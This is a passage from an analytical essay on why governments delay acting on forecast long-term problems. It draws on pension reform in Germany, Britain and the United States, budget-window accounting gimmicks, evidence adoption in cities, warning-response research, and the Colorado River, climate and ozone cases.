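If waiting gradually reveals who is weaker, a deadlock should become more likely to end as it goes on. Hamann and Prati looked for this pattern in countries with inflation above 40% a year and did not find it. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) accept Hamann and Prati's suggestion that people in those countries had learned to live with inflation. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

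Alesina and colleagues studied rich and poor countries between 1960 and 2003, counting a deficit above 4.75% of GDP as a crisis. In the year after a crisis, governments cut the deficit by 1.5% of GDP on average, and by a further 1.9 points where voters elected the president directly. They also cut more when one party controlled both the executive and the legislature, and less when the executive faced many checks. In years with a presidential or similar election, they hardly cut at all. These results fit the idea that a standoff ends when one side can impose its terms. But an unusually large deficit often shrinks by itself, and Alesina and colleagues caution that a government able to act fast may also be able to make its opponents bear the burden.

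Pension reforms seem to follow the economy too. In *What drives pension reforms in the OECD?*, Beetsma, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) collected the pension measures of rich countries from 1970 to 2017. Governments were more likely to cut pensions in bad times and to expand them in good ones. Ageing across all the countries explained the general trend towards reform, but a country's own ageing did not explain when it acted. A follow-up, *OECD Pension reform* (2023), found that changes in population projections had no effect on the timing either.

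Guardiancich and Guidi (2020), in *The political economy of pension reforms in Europe under financial stress*, found that between 2006 and 2015, governments in the European Union reformed pensions when investors demanded higher returns for the risk of lending to them. The underlying pension problem, however, had barely changed in twenty years.

A recession makes waiting more harmful, so these results roughly fit the war-of-attrition model. But Romp, who worked on both OECD studies, points out that crises can't explain why governments expand pensions during booms. The same group reported on VoxEU that political variables made almost no difference, which is a problem for any theory in which parties and institutions matter. Perhaps the variables were too crude, since knowing which party governs doesn't tell us how unequal a bargain the two sides are fighting over.

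### Why Britain deferred the pain and the United States paid early

Alesina and Drazen assume that the terms of a concession are fixed and that the losing side pays as soon as it concedes. In a pension dispute, though, the two sides can also agree to make someone else pay later, and Jacobs built his theory around this possibility.

Jacobs observes that business federations, unions and pensioners' associations follow pension finances far more closely than voters do, and look well past the next election. Despite this foresight, he thinks they prefer delayed redistribution to policy investment, because redistribution removes their own future problem and costs them nothing today. They accept an investment only when the people who would lose from redistribution can block it. In Jacobs's theory, veto points can therefore encourage one kind of painful reform by closing off the alternative that powerful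 groups prefer, whereas political scientists usually expect veto points to prevent such reforms.

Margaret Thatcher's government originally proposed a pension reform that would cost more at first in return for later savings. It would abolish the state's earnings-related pension for everyone retiring after 2010 and make workers save in an employer's scheme or a private account instead. The state would still owe the pensions people had already earned, so contributors would pay for the old system and the new one at once. Firms with their own schemes would face an immediate rise of 3 percentage points in payroll contributions. The Treasury would lose £1 billion in the first year, about as much as the final version of the reform was expected to cost over five years. By 2033, however, the original proposal would save £26 billion a year at 1985 prices.

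Employers had a lot to gain from reform, because without it the contributions they shared with workers would rise from 2% of earnings in 1991 to 10.6% in 2033. They still objected to the plan, and Jacobs argues that they saw a cheaper way to get most of the saving if the government simply cut future pensions. Unions and welfare groups opposed cuts but couldn't stop them, because the Conservatives had an enormous majority and two parties were splitting the left-wing vote. The chancellor had disliked the cost of the plan from the beginning, and employers' complaints helped him win the argument in cabinet. Future pensioners bore most of the cost of the reform that passed in 1986.

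In the United States, neither side could impose a bargain like that. In 1977 President Carter wanted to charge employers and high earners more, and to pay for some pensions out of general taxation for the first time. Business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts. They especially feared general taxation because it would let Congress raise benefits without raising the payroll tax. Their allies on the congressional tax committees blocked Carter's plan, while allies of the unions and pensioners blocked the cuts. With the money running out, both sides settled for a quick rise in the payroll tax, which was nobody's first choice. In 1983 a Republican Senate and a Democratic House again blocked each other's favourite solutions, and most of the compromise was again an investment.

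Both American reforms followed a cash shortage and the British one did not, so the shortage alone might explain the difference. Jacobs tests this against Canada, whose main public pension fund was in no immediate danger when the federal government and the provinces agreed in 1998 to raise contributions early. Ontario's government, which was close to business, had wanted to cut benefits and cap contributions. Quebec's government, which had links to the unions, had wanted contributions to rise over time. Each province could veto the other's plan.

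Canada is useful evidence that veto points can lead to investment without a crisis, but it is only one case in a comparison of four reforms. Jacobs also chose reforms by politicians who were fairly safe from voters at the time, so his cases can show what sort of reform such politicians choose, but they are weak evidence of how often politicians are in that position.

### The United States since 1983

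Congress has made no further investment in Social Security since 1983, although the United States still has the same veto points. This is consistent with Jacobs's argument that dispersed power is not enough to produce such investment, because politicians also need some protection from voters. Where they have no protection and no way to shift the cost, he expects "no policy change at all". In 1977 and 1983, the threat of missed pension payments protected politicians because they could tell voters that the alternative was worse. The retirement fund has not faced a threat that close since then.

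Jacobs (2011) adds in *Governing for the Long Term* that the distant effects of a policy are hard to predict. This is less of an obstacle for Social Security, where the trustees publish projected effects every year, but the obstacles of electoral risk and interest groups still apply.

This explanation fits the American record, but perhaps too easily. In Jacobs's account, protection can come from a crisis, a weak opposition, an inattentive public or the design of the pension scheme. Someone who knows the outcome can usually find one of these behind a reform, or argue that there was too little protection when reform failed. A proper test would have to measure protection before anyone knew the outcome.

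The 2015 rescue of the disability fund comes closer to testing Jacobs's argument, because that fund was about to run out. The veto points didn't make anyone pay early, since Congress could still draw on the retirement fund. Sharing reserves will help much less in 2032, when it would delay the shortfall by only about two years. Congress could still turn to general taxation or borrowing, as business groups feared in 1977. If it does so while those groups' allies could stop it, that will be strong evidence against Jacobs.

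Polarisation is a rival explanation for the delay. Alesina and Drazen treat the share of the cost that the loser must pay as a rough measure of it. In 1983 each party gave up something, so neither risked a disastrous defeat. If one party will now accept only tax rises and the other only benefit cuts, each has more to gain by holding out. Yet Republicans and Democrats voted together for the Social Security Fairness Act, which raised benefits and brought the shortfall nearer, so polarised parties can still agree on pensions when the cost falls later.

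The lack of a deadline explains more of the record than polarisation does, including the failed attempts at reform and the two laws that made the shortfall worse. It can't be a complete explanation either, since Canada acted without a deadline. The next few years should help show which matters more. If the parties settle shortly before the retirement fund runs out, the lack of a deadline was what had held them back. If they fail to agree and let benefits fall in 2032, polarisation will look much more important.

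### Avoiding blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame for losses than about winning credit for benefits, because voters notice losses more. Paul Pierson applied the idea to welfare cuts. As Jacobs summarises it, a government can escape punishment by hiding a loss, for example in an obscure change to the formula for annual increases, or by dividing its potential opponents, for example by exempting today's pensioners.

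Jacobs objects that Thatcher had better opportunities to avoid blame than the Americans and still invested less. She controlled the details of the law, and the earnings-related pension scheme was less than ten years old, so few promises had been made under it and it would have been fairly cheap to replace. This is a fair objection to using blame avoidance to explain who invests. But a government that is good at hiding losses may well prefer to put them in the distant future, where they are easiest to hide, in which case Thatcher's choice is about what Pierson would expect.

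Politicians can also share the blame. Schludi (2001) compared France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and similar countries and found that pension reform depended critically on whether the government could build a consensus for it, for example with the parliamentary opposition. Kohl had such a consensus in 1989. Friedrich Merz's coalition contains the same two large parties, but together they no longer represent most of the electorate. The commission behind the coalition's reform included politicians as well as experts, but on the day it reported, welfare associations and opposition parties were already preparing to fight its main proposals and some Social Democrats were critical too, according to ntv's *Nach der Kommissionsarbeit folgt der politische Kampf um die Rente* (2026).

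In September the far-right AfD won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt. Il Foglio's *Pensions are the Old Continent's age-related ailment* (2026) reports that Lars Klingbeil, the finance minister and Social Democratic leader, then called the pension reform into question, with two more state elections less than three weeks away. Sharing the blame for a reform does little to protect the parties that agreed to it when a strong party outside the agreement can win over angry voters.

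### Have older voters made reform impossible in Germany?

All these explanations allow for reform eventually, but Sinn and Uebelmesser (2002), in *Pensions and the path to gerontocracy in Germany*, predicted that Germany would run out of time to reform. They considered a reform that would make pension contributions one percentage point lower in every future year and cut pensions to match. A 30-year-old would gain overall, paying less for decades before receiving a smaller pension, while a 60-year-old would lose because the lower contributions would last only a few years before retirement.

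For each year, they calculated the break-even age, at which a voter would neither gain nor lose from the reform, and compared it with the median voter's age. If the median voter is younger than the break-even age, most voters gain and the reform can pass. The break-even age would rise by three years between 2000 and 2030, but the median age would rise faster. In 2012, 51.4% of eligible voters would still gain. That majority would disappear in about 2015, and by 2018, 53.0% would lose. They concluded that after 2016 Germany would be a "gerontocracy", in which the old could use their majority to exploit the young.

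The year was less certain than it looked. Sinn and Uebelmesser had put it at 2023 in a working paper a year earlier, and when the two camps are so close in size, a small change in the assumptions moves the date a long way. They assumed that people of all ages vote at the same rate and in their own financial interest. They acknowledged that older people might care about their descendants or fear that the young would emigrate, and that many voters would not know whether they stood to gain.

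Some later events seem to support the prediction. The government guaranteed the level of pensions in 2018, and parliament extended the guarantee in 2025. Adolph (2025), in *The gerontocracy strikes again*, saw the extension as further evidence that German policy favours the old. Sinn and Uebelmesser had also warned that an older majority might undo earlier reforms, and the guarantee more or less undid the sustainability factor.

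The timing fits less well. Politicians had started to make exceptions to the formula as early as 2008, and Potrafke (2016) recalls that the governing parties agreed at the end of 2013 on higher pensions for mothers and early retirement without deductions. By Sinn and Uebelmesser's calculation, most voters would still have gained from cuts at that point, so the loss of the young majority did not cause these decisions.

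Older voters don't oppose every reform. EconPol's *On the political feasibility of increasing the legal retirement age* summarises research in which a rise of one percentage point in the elderly share of the population increased the legal retirement age by 0.3 to 0.5 years. In the paper's own analysis of German survey data, people who have just retired are the most in favour of a later retirement age. They wouldn't have to work longer themselves, and having more contributors would make their pensions safer.

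Workers approaching retirement may be the hardest people to persuade, and Germany has many of them. Pimpertz and Schüler, in *The interplay of economic reasoning, voter preferences and party manifestos*, put the median German voter's age at 52. They report that the public would rather pay higher contributions than accept smaller pensions or a later retirement age, although younger contributors are more willing to accept both.

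The commission's plan to link the pension age to life expectancy from 2031 would affect these older workers very little. The pension age would rise by six months per decade, so someone aged 60 in 2026 would have to work about a month longer, and someone aged 30 about a year and a half. The coalition's compromise on early retirement is similarly gradual. If parliament passes the package, Sinn and Uebelmesser will have been wrong that an older electorate would rule out further reform, although it will have passed partly because it affects the older voters they worried about so little.

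## What happens to a forecast inside government?

Voters and interest groups can stop a proposed reform, but many forecasts never lead to a proposal. Statisticians project the population, and actuaries or economists turn the projection into pension costs. A minister then has to ask officials for options for reform, the cabinet has to choose one, and parliament has to pass it. The process can stall at any of these steps without anybody deciding against reform.

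### From the statistical office to the budget

Thirty of the mostly rich countries in the OECD produce long-term assessments of their public finances, according to a 2023 survey in the OECD's *Objective economic assumptions*. These typically extend 31 to 50 years ahead. Governments build their budgets on forecasts for the next few years, not usually on these assessments, and only ten countries include them in the budget document. Before each budget, forecasters and ministers spend weeks working out how every new measure would change the short-term figures, but they have no deadline for doing the same with a report about 2060.

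Responsibility is often divided too. Four senior officials sign the Social Security trustees' report, but none of them can change payroll taxes or benefits. Congress can, but no law requires it to respond. In Britain in 1985, the ministers who wanted to replace the state's earnings-related pension needed the support of a chancellor who disliked the immediate cost.

Ministers also have more urgent things to do. The French government suspended its points-system bill when the pandemic began and never went back to it. Something will nearly always be more urgent than a problem thirty years away, so each postponement can look sensible by itself.

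When ministers do have time, they need a worked-out measure to adopt. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems and solutions meet only in brief "policy windows". Balzer and Vargas Lama add in *Why linear policymaking no longer fits complex challenges* that these windows often close before a government can make a large change. Rocard's White Paper led to a debate instead of a bill. In 2003, by contrast, a German commission gave the government a finished formula, the sustainability factor, which became law the next year. The commission also recommended a higher pension age, but the government did not decide on that until 2007. Having a measure ready evidently helps, though it may not be enough if the measure is unpopular.

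### What the budget window leaves out

Congress judges most bills by their effect on the federal budget over the next ten years, known as the budget window. A measure that costs money for ten years and saves far more later therefore counts as an expense, while one that raises money in those years and loses it afterwards counts as a saving.

In 2010 Congress wanted to postpone a cut in Medicare's payments to doctors for six months and had to find the money. It raised some of it by letting companies pay less into their employees' pension funds for a few years. Companies deduct these contributions from their taxable profits, so paying in less meant paying more corporate tax. But they would have to make up the missing contributions later, and would then pay less tax. The Tax Policy Center's *Gaming the Budget Window* gives the approximate figures:

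| Period | Effect on corporate tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | +$6 billion |
| 2017 to 2020 | −$4 billion |
| Ten-year total used by Congress | +$2 billion |
| After 2020 | −$2 billion |
| Total over all years | About zero |

Congress could spend the $2 billion on doctors' fees because the matching loss fell just outside the budget window. It in effect borrowed from later budgets, and it left company pension funds with less money in the meantime.

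Congress used this device, called "pension smoothing", on a larger scale in 2014. The federal highway fund was running short, and spending on roads and public transport faced a 28% cut, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers employ gimmicks to pay for highway funds* (2014). The Washington Examiner's *Bogus cash pays for roads* reports that smoothing would bring in almost $19 billion over six years and lose about two thirds of that over the next four. The remaining $6.4 billion counted as new revenue, although the losses would continue after 2024. The Congressional Budget Office (2014) estimated that the whole bill would cut deficits by $9.9 billion over those ten years, nearly the same as the $9.8 billion the bill moved from general revenue into the highway fund.

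All of this was public. Roll Call's *For Budgeting Tough Accounting for Gimmicks* (2014) quotes a budget analyst who says that nobody would consider most gimmicks if they didn't help to meet budget rules. But Congress used pension smoothing again in the American Rescue Plan of March 2021, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

The ten-year budget window also makes policy investments look worse than they are. In 1983 Congress approved a higher retirement age that still lowers spending today, but a ten-year estimate would have shown no saving. The trustees' actuaries also assess Social Security over 75 years, however, so the budget window can't be the main reason Congress has not closed the pension shortfall. The window probably does more harm in areas such as flood prevention, where Congress seldom has an official estimate of savings beyond ten years. A longer window would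 help only where forecasters can make useful estimates for later decades, and Henry Aaron objected to long windows for Medicare because he thought they could not.

### Why cities dropped measures that worked

Governments sometimes fail to use evidence even when the measure it supports is cheap, ready to use and unopposed. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit" that helps governments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One trial tested whether a simpler letter would persuade more people to pay overdue traffic fines. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

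Starting in 2021, the researchers spent a year asking every department involved whether it had used the new message after the trial. Departments had used it in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. The trial results had little effect on adoption. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had made no difference or made things worse. They were more likely to adopt messages with larger effects, but this pattern could have been due to chance.

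Whether the city had already been sending a similar message mattered far more. When a trial had changed an existing message, the city adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases. When a trial had introduced a new kind of message, the city kept it in only 6 of 52 cases, even though two of the new messages had raised the response by more than 20 percentage points. The gap between the two adoption rates was 55 points, while the researchers, nudge-unit staff and others who had predicted the results expected 11.

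DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organisational inertia. If a department already sends out a reminder, some employee has the job of sending it and only needs to change the text. If the reminder existed only for the trial, somebody has to decide to send it again and find the staff to do it. The cities that dropped new messages had stopped sending anything, rather than going back to an older wording.

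The researchers also checked other explanations for the gap. Printing and postage can't account for it, because the gap was about as large for electronic messages. It also remained when they compared trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities were run don't explain it. Staff had not forgotten what the trials found, since 14 of the 15 who mentioned the results remembered them correctly. When city employees rated seven options, they said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and that stronger evidence and reminders would help least.

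The cities' messages, such as a letter about traffic fines, were easier to adopt than a pension reform would be. They cost very little, and the cities had dealt with any legal or political objections before the trials began. City staff also didn't have to guess how voters would react, which legislators often get wrong. Large measures often lack these advantages, so governments might adopt fewer than 27% of them even when the evidence is good. But large measures are also more likely to get the attention from leaders that city staff said they lacked. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yang of 633 policy experiments in China, including carbon trading and insurance for farmers, in which the government extended 54% nationwide. Large measures therefore need not have a lower adoption rate, at least when a central government has organised the experiments itself.

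The 27% is therefore weak evidence about pensions, but inertia may still matter there. Germany's sustainability factor changed a formula the government already applied every year, while the investment fund that its pension commission proposed in 2026 would be new and is not yet law. But the pension age was also a number in an existing law, and raising it took longer. Inertia is a better explanation for neglected technical measures than for reforms that millions of people oppose. A government may also ignore good evidence for one measure because it prefers another. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) points out that policymakers usually choose between several options, and that how well an option fits existing practice can matter more than the evidence behind it.

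### When leaders ignore a warning

Researchers who study war have faced a similar puzzle for decades. In *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, George and Holl (1997) accepted the common view that governments have little chance of preventing a conflict without early warning, but they distinguished getting a warning from responding to it. They argued that leaders often have enough warning but remain passive, partly because taking it seriously would force them to make an unpleasant decision. If so, better forecasts alone won't help much.

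Intelligence specialists make a similar distinction. The CIA's *Review Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2025) describes a book that separates failures to detect and report a threat from policymakers' failures to act on the report. The review also repeats the remark "You warned me, but you did not convince me," attributed to former secretary of state Henry Kissinger.

*Warning about War* (2020), by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. It examines how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Whether a warning led policymakers to pay attention, change their minds and act depended on the kind of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. In King's College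 London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer said these findings challenge the usual tendency to blame unreceptive leaders.

Pension forecasts have got past the first two stages, since governments publish them and say they believe them. Governments must still put the problem ahead of others and find a response, and even a very good warning may fail at these later stages. American intelligence agencies correctly forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, including its likely timing, and the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver a warning. A former insider argues in The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* that the policy response was still too weak. That may be right, but it isn't obvious what response would have stopped the invasion.

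Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins extended the idea to companies and domestic policy in *Predictable Surprises* (2004). They define a predictable surprise as an event that catches people unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to foresee it. One of their main examples is the attacks of 11 September 2001. Government auditors had been reporting for years that airport security was weak, and people could see this without knowing the hijackers' plan.

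Bazerman and Watkins combine psychological, organisational and political causes that other researchers tend to study separately. They also list signs for recognising such a problem in advance. For example, leaders know the problem exists and is getting worse, and fixing it would bring definite losses now for uncertain benefits later. The Social Security shortfall fits this description well. But so do many other problems, and a government can't use the list to decide which to tackle first.

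The usual objection to this research is that it relies on hindsight. After a disaster, investigators look for people who predicted it, and they nearly always find some. Nobody investigates a disaster that never happened, so people forget the warnings that proved false. Some of the warnings quoted after the Rwandan genocide were also vaguer or less credible than they later seemed.

Suppose officials issue 100 warnings, leaders ignore them all, and 10 come true. Inquiries into those ten disasters will each find that leaders ignored a correct warning. But leaders who acted on every warning would have been wrong 90 times. If prevention always works and costs $1 billion per warning, acting on all of them costs $100 billion, which is worthwhile only if the average disaster would have cost more than $10 billion.

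Acting on a bad warning can also do great harm. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 after warnings that it had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out to be false. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly forecast that swine flu would spread, but was slow to explain that the virus was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries overreacted.

The charge of hindsight is much weaker for pensions, because the trustees have published a forecast every year. Anybody can count the mistaken forecasts along with the accurate ones, so the evidence on ageing does not depend on picking out a few forecasters who turned out to be right.

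### Numbers, ranges and dates

Officials may also respond differently depending on how a forecaster expresses uncertainty. Intelligence agencies often prefer words such as "likely" to percentages, partly because they worry that numbers will make a guess look scientific and encourage rash decisions. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). They had 407 national security officials, most of them senior military officers, read about imaginary operations, with the chances given either in words or as percentages.

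One group of 199 read about a hostage rescue with moderate odds. Those who saw the odds as percentages were less willing to approve it than those who saw them in words (an average of 4.52 out of 7, compared with 5.33) and more willing to wait for more information (4.11, compared with 3.14). Another group of 208 read three scenarios, and percentages made no significant difference to their support overall. In the same moderate hostage scenario, however, percentages lowered support by 0.92 points, much as they had in the first group. Numbers therefore seem to make officials more cautious in some decisions, the opposite of what the agencies feared.

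More caution could speed up or delay action on a long-range problem. A minister who reads that a pension fund has an 80% chance of running out might act sooner or ask for another study. If a scenario has no probability, as with those the British government has published for AI, a minister has even less to weigh against the drawbacks of acting.

Officials are also fairly poor at estimating probabilities themselves. Friedman and colleagues found that using numbers made officials more overconfident, especially the least accurate ones. But *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study with 1,894 participants, found that two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgement.

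For *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested how 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference used a range of forecasts. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their country's delegation. The policymakers first estimated the chances of different amounts of warming by 2100. Their median estimate for staying below 2°C was 8%, yet the conference later adopted a goal of staying "well below" 2°C.

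The researchers then showed the policymakers what climate models predicted for a particular path of emissions and asked for new estimates based on that path. About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, and another 61% moved towards it, but on average their answers stayed closer to their original beliefs than to the models. Business students given the same task moved further towards the forecast. The policymakers may have trusted their own expertise too much, and negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position.

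Bosetti and colleagues showed some participants only the average forecast and a range covering 90% of the models' estimates. Others also saw a dot for each model, and their answers were generally closer to the forecasts. The dots made no significant difference to the students, which is a good reason to test such charts on officials. But the study measured what people believed, and a negotiator who accepts a forecast may still do nothing about it.

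None of these experiments tested a named date, such as the year a fund will run out. Congress did act shortly before such dates in 1983 and 2015, but probably because payments would otherwise have been late or smaller, rather than because a date is easier to understand than a percentage. A date can also encourage delay, because a fund that will last until 2032 doesn't need rescuing in 2026. When Congress does act, it may do only enough to postpone the date. The highway bill of August 2014 kept the highway fund solvent until the following May.

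## Do the same explanations hold for slow crises other than ageing?

Pensions may be a special case, because one national legislature can usually reform them and the forecasts are better than for most long-range problems. If the explanations for delay are sound, they should also apply to other slow crises. A rough test is to compare the Colorado River and climate change, where governments have been slow, with the ozone layer and the year 2000 computer fault, where people acted in time.

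### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people, but governments have promised its users more than it carries. A 1922 compact allows the four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) to use 7.5 million acre-feet a year, and Arizona, California and Nevada to use the same amount downstream. An acre-foot is roughly what one household uses in a year. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million, which makes 16.5 million in all.

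According to the Congressional Research Service's *Responding to Drought in the Colorado River Basin*, the governments that approved the Colorado River Compact assumed an average flow of 16.4 million acre-feet a year. The average from 1906 to 2024 was about 14.6 million, and since 2000 it has been 12.4 million. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average for the last seven years at 10.3 million, 32% below the twentieth-century average.

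For decades the excess promises did little harm, because the upstream states never used their full share and two reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, covered shortfalls in dry years, much as Social Security's reserves cover its deficits.

In December 2012, the federal government and all seven Colorado River Basin states accepted a forecast of water shortage. It came from a study they had jointly paid for and written, which projected that demand would exceed supply by more than 3.2 million acre-feet a year by 2060 (Department of the Interior, *Secretary Salazar Releases Colorado River Basin Study Projecting Major Imbalances*, 2012). Anne Castle, the department's assistant secretary for water, called the study "a call to action". It listed more than 150 proposals, but choosing between them was outside its scope.

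The states did agree on drought plans in 2019, a lag of seven years if those plans count as action. The federal government has delivered less water to Arizona, Nevada and Mexico since 2020. In 2024 the three downstream states agreed to save 3 million acre-feet between 2023 and 2026, and Congress paid for much of the saving, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026). But the reservoirs kept falling. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that together they hold less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

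The states also had a deadline, because the main operating rules dated from 2007 and were due to expire at the end of 2026. In 2024 the upstream and downstream states put forward rival plans to replace them. According to *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the federal dams, then assessed six alternatives, but the states did not agree on any of them. CalMatters' *Band-Aid, not a cure* (2026) found that no state, water agency or federal official had shown the power or the will to break the deadlock.

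On 21 August 2026 the Department of the Interior adopted its own ten-year framework, with detailed rules for two years at a time. The department will deliver 1.25 million acre-feet a year less to the downstream states in 2027 and 2028. ABC News' *Federal government orders steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026) lists the cuts those states had negotiated in May: 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada. Arizona would lose 27% of its entitlement and California only 10%, because in 1968 Congress approved Arizona's canal to Phoenix and Tucson on condition that California's supply took priority in a drought. The department ordered no cuts upstream, where it has less legal authority. Under the framework, it could eventually reduce downstream supplies by up to 3.6 million acre-feet a year.

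Snider (2026, *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona*) describes the framework as dividing the fight into smaller pieces without settling any of the basic disputes. The states' agreements lapsed on 1 October (Winslow, 2026, *The states' agreements for the Colorado River have expired*). By then Nevada had sued the federal government over the plan. Arizona joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the cuts would devastate its economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). In early November the government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The Colorado River Research Group thinks court decisions are replacing bargaining between the states.

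The war of attrition model fits this dispute well. Each group of states can hold out and hope that a court will read the compact its way, and the reservoirs let them wait without much loss until the water was nearly gone. Jacobs's theory fits less well. He expects powerful groups to accept early costs when each can stop the others from shifting the burden. These states could block one another, yet they shifted part of the burden to the federal government, which helped pay for their largest recent saving.

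The Colorado River case also weakens the argument that Congress has failed to fix Social Security for lack of a deadline. The states had almost twenty years' notice that the river's rules would expire, and they still missed the deadline. Perhaps a deadline works only if missing it would be worse for everyone than a compromise. The upstream states got no compulsory cuts when they missed this one.

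### Climate change

Forecasters of global warming have a good record. Zeke Hausfather and three co-authors tested 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that ten matched the warming that followed. A projection can fail because the model gets the climate wrong or because the modellers misjudge future greenhouse gas emissions. After the researchers corrected for misjudged emissions, 14 of the 17 matched.

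James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, showed about 50% too much warming. He had assumed that methane and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer would increase much faster than they did. Governments limited those chemicals under the ozone agreement, and that successful policy made his forecast look worse than it was.

Nearly every government accepted the general forecast by joining the United Nations climate convention of 1992. Sprinz and Tørstad (2026), in *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy*, point out that the convention aimed to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level but gave no date and no means of doing so. Governments therefore acknowledged the problem without committing to the cost of addressing it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a global goal of balancing emissions and removals in the second half of this century.

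Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion in 2025. They would probably have risen further without climate policy, and they have fallen in Europe and the United States. But warming is about to pass 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement.

Governments have promised a good deal more. Sprinz and Tørstad cite studies in which countries' long-term plans would keep warming just below 2°C if governments carried them out in full. Their review of 72 articles is mostly about why people doubt that governments will. The central problem is what economists call time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan for a future date may no longer look best when that date arrives.

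Suppose a government promises in 2026 to close a coal plant in 2040. The closure will put people out of work, so whoever is in office in 2040 will be tempted to keep the plant open. Investors can see this in 2026, so they build fewer wind farms to replace it, which makes it even harder to close. Their doubts are reasonable, since Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014, two years after introducing it, and the United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice.

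The risk of repeal can justify waiting, but it can also be a reason to act sooner. In a model by Johannes Urpelainen that Sprinz and Tørstad describe, a "green" government that expects to lose office to a "brown" one does more immediately than it would if it expected to stay. Climate measures often have effects that outlast the policy. For example, a wind farm keeps producing electricity after a government ends the subsidy that paid for it.

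Researchers used to blame the slow progress mainly on free-riding, where each country leaves emissions cuts to others because it benefits from their cuts anyway. Sprinz and Tørstad find that researchers have increasingly turned to conflicts inside countries, between those who would gain from the change and those who would lose. In Spain, coal-mining areas that received help under a "just transition" agreement gave the government more votes. In Milan, people affected by a ban on polluting cars received no compensation and moved towards the populist party Lega. These are two local studies of quite different policies, but they suggest that voters object to bearing the cost themselves rather than to long-term policy as such.

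Paying people to adapt can also lead them to defend the policy. The review cites a Dutch subsidy for households with solar panels, which parliament kept in 2023 because so many people had already bought them. But parliament voted the following year to end the scheme from 2027.

A disaster may make governments less likely to act, contrary to what many people expect. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, argue that a disaster makes voters worry more about the climate but uses up the money and attention a government needs to cut emissions. As an illustration, they look at the storms of 1990, which were exceptionally frequent in Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Over the next decade, those four countries passed fewer laws to limit emissions than twelve others in Western Europe.

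Galanis and colleagues do not treat this as a test of their theory because it covers only 16 countries. A count of laws also doesn't measure their strength, and Denmark introduced one of the world's first carbon taxes in 1992.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 and a few other countries did the same, but other uses of CFCs kept growing.

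Forecasts of ozone loss were far less settled than forecasts of the number of pensioners. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. In 1985 governments accepted in the Vienna Convention that there was a risk, but they did not limit any chemical. The same year, British scientists reported a seasonal "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists announced the first strong evidence that CFCs caused the hole.

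The protocol took effect in 1989, four years after the Vienna Convention and 15 after the original hypothesis. Governments soon tightened it, and rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996.

The structure of the industry helped, because only a few companies made CFCs and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. DuPont had fought controls in the 1970s, but in 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit. By then it expected to be able to sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created the demand. It also expected new American rules, and an international agreement would bind its foreign competitors too. It is unclear which consideration mattered more. Causation may also have run in both directions, with the prospect of regulation prompting the development of the substitutes that made regulation possible.

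The costs were also small compared with the benefits. Official American estimates, compared by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, put the cost of the protocol to the United States at $21 billion and the benefit at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the benefit would have been about $1.4 trillion, so the United States had little reason to free-ride. Because poorer countries had more reason to do so, governments restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement and set up a fund to help poorer members pay for the change.

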